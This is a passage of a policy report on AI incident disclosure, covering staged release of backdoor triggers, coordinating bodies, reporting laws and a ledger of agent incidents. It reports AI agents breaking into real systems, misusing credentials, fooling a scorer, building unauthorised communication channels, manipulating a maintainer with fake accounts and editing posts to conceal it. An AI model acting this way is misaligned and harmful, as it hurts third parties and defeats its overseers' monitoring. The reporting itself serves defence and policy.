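A detailed warning can show readers how to carry out the attack it describes. If a warning about a backdoored adapter includes the trigger phrase, anyone who reads it could use the phrase against companies that haven't yet removed the adapter. Defenders can find the file by its name and hash, and an outsider can learn very little from those. The coordinator can therefore release the name and hash well before the phrase.

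The repository and the base model's developer get everything in the first stage, including the phrase. Response teams get the record above in the second stage. The public advisory comes next, giving the file's names, dates and hash and describing the behaviour in general terms. Once affected companies have had time to remove the adapter, the researcher can publish the discovery method, and perhaps the phrase if other researchers need it to check the work.

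Publishing a hash of the phrase would not keep it secret. A powerful graphics card can make ten billion guesses a second, so it could try all 125 trillion possible three-token phrases in about three and a half hours. It would be safer to give the phrase only to teams that find the file, or to have a trusted coordinator test those teams' models.

Delaying publication also puts users at risk. Removing the adapter from the repository doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and some of those people will hear of the problem only through a public advisory. If there is evidence that someone is already using the phrase, the coordinator should publish the file's details at once, even if some vendors aren't ready.

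Jailbreaks are harder to disclose in stages because the prompt a defender needs for testing is also the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers before then. Without a deadline, a company could avoid embarrassment by never finishing the fix.

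## Which bodies coordinate AI security across industries

A bank, a hospital and a retailer could all install the backdoored adapter, and each might mistake the problem for a local fault. A cross-industry AI-CSIRT would collect the three reports, find the common cause and warn other organizations. In the United States, several bodies each do part of this work, but none does all of it.

| Body | Who set it up, and when | Who takes part | What it receives | What it can do |
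|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) | Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, 2023 | Its own staff, with outside specialists as needed | Reports of attacks on AI systems and of flaws in them | Analyse reports and coordinate disclosure |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers, 2023; sharing agreement in 2025 | Six large AI developers | Members' warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Pass warnings to other members |
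| Government AI-ISAC | Proposed by the White House in 2025 | Nobody yet | Would receive threat information from AI companies | Would alert government and industry |
| Private AI-ISAC | An association of sharing groups, 2025 | No members named at its launch | Threat information, by its own account | Analyse and circulate it, by its own account |
| Gold Eagle | White House, July 2026 | Government agencies, AI developers and infrastructure companies | Software vulnerabilities that AI has found | Check and rank them, and coordinate fixes |
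| Super Intelligence Force | White House, October 2026 | Federal government; CISA has no visible role | No public reporting procedure | Coordinate the government's dealings with industry |

### Carnegie Mellon's response team

AISIRT is the closest of these to a full AI-CSIRT. It belongs to the institute where CERT began in 1988. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that researchers at the institute decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own team. AISIRT started work that August and was fully operational by October.

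Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's work at the RSA security conference in 2024. Their data showed a steady rise in attacks on AI systems and in attacks that use AI. They also pointed out that some low-level programs that run on GPUs can leak sensitive data from memory. The team looks for ordinary software flaws, weaknesses in how models learn and respond, and flaws that let an attacker combine the two.

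According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, AISIRT covers AI systems ranging from commercial and lifestyle services to critical infrastructure. In practice it seems to concentrate on national security. Infosecurity Magazine says it focuses on systems used by defence and national security organisations, and the Software Engineering Institute's podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024) says its purpose is to protect national assets. The advice firm could report its assistant through the same web form that CERT/CC uses for software flaws, but AISIRT might not treat the report as a priority.

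The team has four parts: one responds to incidents, one builds tools for finding vulnerabilities, one maintains a framework for managing them, and one keeps track of new developments. Its staff include system administrators, network engineers, machine learning specialists and threat researchers. The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected.

From the first six months, McIlvenny and Touhill concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, so response teams can adapt the procedures they already have. They found flaws throughout AI systems, not only in the models. The systems' complexity made it harder to sort reports and diagnose faults, and the tools for finding flaws weren't good enough yet. They recommended training people who build AI in secure development, and simulating attacks throughout development, which can expose serious weaknesses early.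 McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

These lessons seem plausible, and participants in NIST's workshop two years later described similar difficulties with diagnosis. But the team doesn't appear to have published its caseload, so outsiders can't tell how many cases the lessons come from or how many incidents the team has helped to resolve. The team was still active in July 2026, when Carnegie Mellon University described it as one of the reviewers of flaw reports from FLARE-AI.

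### Sharing among AI developers

Large AI developers share warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association launched in July 2023. All of its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

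The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned data; threats, such as the methods of someone trying to steal or manipulate a model; and signs of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety or security. For example, a member could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model or to create training examples that fix the same weakness. Members may not use the information to make a better product. The Forum has also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep members within competition law.

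Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that confidentiality agreements in jailbreak programmes may prevent a researcher from warning a second company. Under this arrangement, the developer that received the report could pass it on through the Forum instead. The Forum has already helped to notify researchers at other members about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. It could not have reached SpaceXAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, because SpaceXAI isn't a member.

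All the evidence of results comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms, but gave no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. Even a yearly count of such fixes would be better evidence, and the Forum could publish one without revealing any attack.

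The Forum's small membership matters most in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI is a member and Hugging Face isn't. If OpenAI had used the Forum in May 2026 to report that its agents were misusing exposed credentials, the warning would have gone to five competitors but not to Hugging Face, whose site the agents were using. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI developers first and is exploring exchanges with governments. That first step doesn't include companies that only rent a model, like the advice firm.

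The Frontier Model Forum doesn't investigate incidents either. It thinks the affected developer should lead the response, with outside experts and government agencies helping in serious cases. It also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented at NIST's May workshop.

### Two centres called AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share threat information across critical infrastructure industries such as energy, water and finance. It assigned this jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably exchange warnings through it and brief the government,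 which could then quickly alert other organisations to a vulnerable model or a new kind of malware.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo with several options was still going through government agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were trying not to duplicate private groups and hadn't settled how government and industry would share the leadership. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel a need to set up a parallel group later. The government seems not to have announced a launch since then, so its AI information-sharing centre is best regarded as a proposal.

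A private group had started using the name four months before Andersen spoke. In October 2025, AI-ISAC's press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a centre hosted by the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a group of information sharing organisations that has an office at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The private AI-ISAC aims to be a "globally trusted platform" for information about AI threats and defences, and it advertises 24-hour monitoring.

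The press release lists two former Homeland Security officials as speakers at a launch webinar, but no member companies or cases. It is weak evidence that the centre does what the release describes, and it can't show how active the centre has been since. A company advised to "contact the AI-ISAC" should check which organisation the advice refers to before handing over any evidence.

### Gold Eagle

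Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026, handles vulnerabilities that AI models have discovered in ordinary software. It doesn't investigate attacks on AI systems. If an AI model found a flaw in the web server behind the advice firm's assistant, the finder could report it to Gold Eagle, but poisoning of the assistant's training data would be outside its scope.

President Trump ordered the Gold Eagle programme in June because advanced AI models could now find flaws in large amounts of software. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that officials feared attackers would use such models against hospitals, banks and energy networks. So the programme brings together AI developers, including those of open-source models, and companies that run essential services, partly so that they don't all search the same software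 for flaws.

When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive reports, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mondaq later named the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as Gold Eagle's managers. They check reports, pass confirmed flaws to software makers through VINCE and advise on which to fix first. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. CISA tells people with an active incident to report it through existing channels.

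In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, says the platform is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and will use AI to sort them. He argues that most software vulnerabilities can safely be ignored, and he wants proof of what a flaw could do before he tells anyone to act. Accurate sorting is therefore important. If the AI received 200,000 reports and wrongly set aside 1% of the 5,000 most serious ones, 50 dangerous flaws would go unfixed until someone noticed.

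In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) interviewed experts who thought that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. There is little public evidence yet to test either opinion.

A case from October 2026 illustrates such coordination. Researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. One researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws, and the security company Wiz independently found both. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme helped coordinate the response for two months, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. PHP's developers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others tested them and prepared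 temporary protections.

The developers released the fixes on 21 October, and CISA and the EU's response team, CERT-EU, issued warnings the same day. By then, technical details and early attack programs were already public. The case suggests that companies and several governments can prepare a joint response in private. MeriTalk credits OpenAI's own programme and doesn't mention Gold Eagle, so the case isn't evidence that Gold Eagle works. Much of MeriTalk's account also comes from OpenAI, which used the announcement to propose a wider disclosure scheme.

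### The White House task force, and CISA's absence from it

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), CISA, which has coordinated critical infrastructure security for years, was "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

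A month later, CISA still had no part in public discussions of the task force. Experts cited in Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*, warned that the new group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency. CISA already has contacts at those companies, while a new body would have to build its own. The task force may still consult CISA out of public view. OpenAI lists both CISA and the task force among the government bodies that it and its partners worked with on the PHP flaws.

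CISA may also have less to contribute than it once did, because many of its staff have left. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the administration proposed in the spring to cut the agency's programmes by $700 million, and notes that money alone couldn't restore the lost experience.

In a report for the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov instead call on the government to designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. They argue that CISA already manages eight sectors and has authority to coordinate across departments, which is needed because AI is spreading into all of them. The new sector would include models, model weights, data centres and chips.

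Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give AI companies access to federal incident response services and threat intelligence, often for free. But in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicts that any attempt to name a lead agency would start a turf war. He also notes that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status. About six weeks later, Trump announced the task force without a visible role for CISA, which fits Hayden's prediction.

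### Coordination outside the United States

The best-documented work in Europe also concerns software vulnerabilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has joined CISA and MITRE as a top-level overseer of CVE identifiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* quotes Chris Gibson, the head of FIRST, supporting this arrangement. He wants regions to contribute to one shared database instead of building their own, because AI models are uncovering so many flaws.

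A shared database would reduce duplicated work on flaws in AI software, such as programs that load model files. It would help much less with backdoored models, because CVE identifiers are poorly suited to learned behaviour.

Organisations in other countries would mostly have to turn to general response teams for AI incidents. EU member states' CSIRTs cooperate through a network, and ENISA provides its secretariat. Japan has a national coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, and Britain has its National Cyber Security Centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has relevant expertise from testing advanced models, but it isn't a response team. A European bank and an American hospital that had both installed the adapter would therefore probably report it to different bodies, and someone at one of those bodies would have to think of contacting the other.

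### AI in the finance, health and retail ISACs

Much of the discussion of AI among existing ISACs is about using it in their own work. At the 2026 RSAC conference, leaders of the finance, health and retail ISACs considered whether AI could help them analyse and distribute warnings (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The Health-ISAC was looking into using AI to send alerts faster and to compile public information for its daily reports.

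Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC was the most sceptical. She worried that AI analysis could break the chain of custody of threat data, so that members would no longer trust where a warning came from. She hadn't seen any product that people trusted to do this analysis. Her concern is reasonable, given the mistakes GPT-5.6 Sol made when it analysed the Hugging Face intrusion.

Denise Anderson, who leads both the Health-ISAC and the National Council of ISACs, said the council was considering a cross-industry working group to exchange advice on using AI responsibly. Such a group might learn of compromised AI systems, but investigating them wouldn't be its job.

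ISAC members have built up trust in one another that a new body would take years to match. In the finance ISAC's early days, banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. Once members could see who was sharing, they shared more. Anderson also recalled an attack in 2012, when hackers linked to Iran mistook a small Midwestern bank for a large one with the same name and knocked it offline. Other members of the ISAC sent staff to help it reopen.

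### The exercises of 2024

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held the first government exercise for an AI security incident on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 specialists spent four hours talking through a simulated attack. They came from US and foreign governments and from companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

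Clayton Romans, who helped lead the collaborative, said CISA learned from the exercise whom to call at each company when an AI incident happens, and the companies learned whom to call in government. Such contacts matter during an incident. Hugging Face and OpenAI lost time in July 2026 partly because their security teams weren't yet comparing evidence. A participant from Palo Alto Networks said the exercise also helped identify possible new threats.

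The second exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure companies that were starting to use AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, including examining how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in several stages and finding out what each side needs from the other. CISA later published the scenarios, and WaterISAC, an existing body for an industry that doesn't build AI, quickly pointed water companies to one of them in *CISA Hosts AI-based Tabletop Exercise*.

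Both exercises were discussions, so they could show who should talk to whom but not whether anyone would spot a real attack. CISA hasn't published measurements such as how long participants took to trace the cause or which warnings they missed. Some of the contacts from 2024 will be out of date because CISA has since lost many staff.

### Whether AI needs a centre of its own

Many industries rely on the same few models. Kelly and Maksimov argue that one attack on AI infrastructure could therefore cascade across several sectors at once. A new centre that received reports from every industry could spot the pattern, even if each industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) saw only one odd case.

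A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose four companies have trouble with the backdoored adapter. Each tells its own sector's ISAC, and an ISAC investigates only when it has two similar reports. If each company is equally likely to belong to any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, there is a 67% chance that all four belong to different ones:

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / 16⁴ = 0.67

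In two cases out of three, no ISAC would investigate, although a single centre would have four reports. Real companies aren't spread so evenly, and if most of the adapter's users are in finance, the finance ISAC would probably notice by itself. The single centre's advantage also disappears if every ISAC shares single reports with the others and includes the file's hash.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the Information Technology ISAC (IT-ISAC) argues that existing centres can already share information about AI threats. It describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that there is no separate ISAC for phishing or malware. An ISAC's job is to assess all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC has its own forums on AI threats, and ISACs exchange information through their national council. The IT-ISAC adds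 that nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows about AI threats with ISACs today.

CISA's recent work supports part of this argument, because it shows that an existing agency can warn about AI-enabled attacks without a new centre. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned government bodies and infrastructure companies that attackers were using AI agents to work faster and hit more targets, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. It said these tools don't change attackers' basic methods or the flaws they exploit. Its advice was mostly familiar, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet and keeping logs where an intruder can't alter them.

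But the comparison with phishing works only when AI is the attacker's tool. When the AI system is the target, the victim's ISAC may have no member that can examine the weights or the training data. The advice firm could tell the finance ISAC about its assistant, but the supplier holds much of the evidence. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in whether a new centre is created, since the centre might compete with it for members and attention.

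Companies would have to learn to trust a new AI-ISAC, as banks did with the finance ISAC, and many would have to report to one more body. The Frontier Model Forum warns that schemes with vague aims can send participants too much low-value information and still fail to reach the people who need a warning. An AI-ISAC could easily have these problems if it accepted everything from attacks using chatbots to poisoned models.

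A cheaper option would be to connect the existing bodies. The Forum includes the developers, the ISACs include many of the companies that use AI, and AISIRT has people who can examine a model. If they agreed on a common record for warnings and each named someone to receive them, they could close much of the gap. This would still leave out developers and users outside these groups.

To help judge whether a new centre is needed, researchers could collect past AI incidents that affected more than one industry and measure the time between the first report in one industry and the first warning in another. If such incidents are rare, or if warnings usually reach other industries within a day or two, the existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are probably enough. Long delays would favour a new centre only if the ISACs had the relevant reports and failed to connect them, because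 a new centre couldn't connect reports that companies never made.

An exercise could test this more directly than the ones in 2024 did. The organisers would invent one compromised model, divide its signs among several ISACs and mix in unrelated faults. They would give the same reports to a single team of similar size, then compare how long each side took to find the common cause and how many false connections it made. They would need to run several rounds, because one lucky analyst could decide the result of a single round.

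## Reporting duties, legal protection and the record of disclosure

Sharing threat information through industry centres is voluntary, but the EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to government. Most of these duties apply only after severe harm, and none requires developers to warn an organisation that their system has broken into. Otherwise, AI companies mostly decide what to disclose, and their lawyers can usually find reasons to disclose little.

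### The EU's AI Act

The Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment, creditworthiness checks and critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

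Six months is much longer than the 30 days that suppliers typically keep prompts and responses. But for most systems, Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, such as identifying situations that create a risk, and doesn't list what each entry must contain. A provider could perhaps comply by logging the time and type of each event but not the text the model read, which investigators would need for a replay.

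Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

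The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which means unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of individuals. The limit is ten days for a death, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* confirms. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

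Article 73 also protects evidence. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that wants to test a theory by retraining its only copy of a faulty model should therefore tell the authority first.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's main high-risk duties, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter and was not postponed. But the rules that define a high-risk system were, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. High-risk systems already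 in use by the relevant date generally stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the advice firm's assistant, because investment advice isn't among the high-risk uses. If the firm also used the assistant to judge clients' creditworthiness, the firm could be the provider of a high-risk system built on someone else's model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list Article 73 reports among the tasks of an investigator with grey-box access. The firm would have that level of access, and it would have 15 days to report an incident whose cause may lie in weights it can't examine.

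The model's supplier may have a separate duty under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty. The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, so for now it matters more than Article 73. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

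Some industries already have to report computer incidents under other EU rules. For them, the draft guidance would limit Article 73 reporting to infringements of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins. A power company, for example, would report everything else through its existing channel. This would avoid duplicate reports, but a form written for ordinary computer failures may have no field for the model version or the agent's trace.

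### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

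Under this narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI could have argued that it owed California no report, though the agents' efforts to fool the scorer make that argument debatable.

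New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days. Under the New York rule, a developer that takes longer to make that determination also has a later reporting deadline.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
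| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
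| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State government | 72 hours |

The harmed organisation is not in the third column, yet it may have to report before the developer does. If an agent sends the advice firm's client list to an outsider, EU data protection law gives the firm 72 hours after it becomes aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority. The same deadline would apply to a company if somebody else's agent broke into its systems and exposed personal data. That company would have to describe the breach without the developer's records, which these AI laws would not require the developer to send.

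### Why companies hold back

Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that an incident with a rogue agent can create liability both for the target, whose data the agent exposed, and for whoever developed or deployed the agent. A detailed public account could give claimants facts they would otherwise have to obtain through the courts. It could also interest several regulators, since the same events may fall under rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy and cybersecurity.

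The legal risk depends on what the agent did. A legal analysis published by Mondaq compares the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute made in July and August 2026. It suggests that US laws against unauthorised computer access may be relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, because their agents got into other organisations' systems. In the institute's case, the most immediate issue may be breach of contract, because its agent broke the terms of use of GitHub, a site where developers share code.

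Companies also worry about losing legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court. Sharing a privileged report with outsiders can end the protection, and a lawyer's involvement doesn't guarantee that a report is privileged in the first place. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give claimants a forensic report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. To reduce their legal risk, some companies may ask investigators to write less down, which would make it harder for anyone to learn from the incident.

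Competition law is a problem mainly when rivals share information. Two developers can exchange the details of a jailbreak with little risk, but if they also agreed when to release their next models, a regulator could treat that as collusion. Trade secrets matter most when the cause of an incident lies in training. OpenAI, for example, kept its training methods out of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion.

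A company can also avoid disclosing an incident by not classing it as a security incident. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* reports a security vendor's comment on a case in which OpenAI's agents built a lasting, unauthorised communication channel. According to the vendor, OpenAI first classed this as model misalignment rather than a security incident, so the public learned of it only when researchers published their findings. The vendor sells access controls and so has a reason to call it a security problem, but a reporting rule that depends on the company's own label will still miss cases like this.

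### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main US protection for companies that share threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets them share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the federal government. (The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA, but the two are separate.) An indicator can be a network address, an attack method or a description of a flaw. A company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

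In return, companies get protection against lawsuits over the sharing itself. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an exemption from antitrust law, protection for legal privilege, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, and precedence over conflicting state law. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) adds that the Act limits how regulators can use what companies share.

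These protections address most of the fears described above, but only for technical information. If OpenAI had sent Hugging Face the addresses its agents were using, the Act would probably have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over sending them, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the intrusion. The Act also does little to protect disclosures about malfunctions. If the advice firm's assistant recommended bad investments without any tampering, the firm would have no cyber threat to describe.

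Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods. It originally ran until 30 September 2025, then lapsed during a government shutdown. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and renewed it until 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law approved on 2 September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes.

As of mid-November, Congress had not extended the Act beyond that date. The House had passed a defence bill that would renew it until 2035 and add a legal definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports. After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain. Another stopgap bill could include a further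 short extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has been the main opponent of a long renewal and wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

It isn't clear how much harm a lapse would do. Industry groups told Congress that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) observes that the 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively, as it did in February. They might be more careful if a lapse looked permanent.

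### Talking to the government without penalty

Companies also need somewhere to discuss incidents frankly. For years they held these discussions with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which could meet in private because it was exempt from the federal law on open advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025. A company invited to its successor, ANCHOR-CI, should find out what legal protection covers what is said there. The 2015 Act would help little, because it protects the sharing of threat indicators and defensive measures, and a conversation about who ignored an alert and why is neither.

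On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to an EconoTimes report citing Reuters. Members also heard about progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting of safety incidents. The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, but as of that date it had adopted no rule and created no legal protection.

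The two discussions concern different companies. A bank that reports an attack is a victim, and there is a good case for not punishing it. A developer whose agent attacked the bank is closer to the cause, and if reporting also gave it immunity, the bank might have nobody to sue. One possible compromise would be to bar regulators from fining the developer on the basis of its report, while still allowing the bank to sue.

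### The Manifold ledger

Manifold Security has tried to measure how companies disclose agent incidents. As of 30 October 2026, its ledger had 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). In each case, an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend. Manifold counted the days from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure and checked which facts the company had released.

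The median delay was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the 59 incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). Manifold also found that companies had not fully disclosed 92% of the core details of the agents' setups, such as the model version, the operator's instructions and the reasoning settings.

Manifold sells AI security and benefits if disclosure looks poor. IT Brew's article also doesn't explain how Manifold decided whether a company had disclosed a cause "fully", so another team might get a different percentage from the same cases.

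The ledger's median of 70 days is counted from the agent's first action, while the EU and California deadlines start when the company finds out. A company that took 60 days to notice an incident and ten to disclose it would match the median and still meet a 15-day limit. The first action can also be hard to define. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after the break-in began, but 92 days after the earliest related agent action it has found.

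The ledger could also understate the delay, because it includes only incidents that are already public and the slowest cases are still missing. An incident from the start of September could appear only if it became public within about 60 days. The median delay for recent incidents may therefore rise as late disclosures come in.

### Three disclosures compared with the ledger

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 was slow, which fits the pattern Manifold describes. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest break-in three months or more after it happened. The disclosure was more informative than most in the ledger. It attributed the incidents to a configuration error and named two of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but not the third,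 an internal model.

The UK's AI Security Institute was much faster. Its security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour staff had declared an incident, stopped every running test and isolated the affected machines, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust. The institute published its report seven days later, on 4 August. The report lists 19 events in which an agent went beyond the test and acted on real systems, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

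The report also described an agent that targeted real people. It researched the maintainer of an open-source project, created fake accounts to make its proposal look popular, and sent messages intended to get people or their AI assistants to run malicious code. When a human reviewer challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The institute told GitHub before publishing, and GitHub suspended the account and helped notify the people affected. Independent copies of the posts mattered because an investigator who looked only at the public ones would have seen the edited versions.

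The institute showed that it is possible to give a detailed account within a week. But it already knew much of the cause, because it had chosen the permissive test conditions itself. As a public body testing companies' models, it also had less to lose from a frank report than a company with customers and shareholders. Even so, it could not say when, if ever, the agent realised it was dealing with real people.

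In the Australian case, OpenAI's notice came after 84 days. An organisation that kept its logs for the typical 90 days would have had six days left to save the earliest ones.

These cases broadly support Manifold on delay, but less clearly on content, because Anthropic and the institute both gave a cause and named models. Large AI developers and public institutes may publish more than the other organisations in the ledger.

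### What a report should contain

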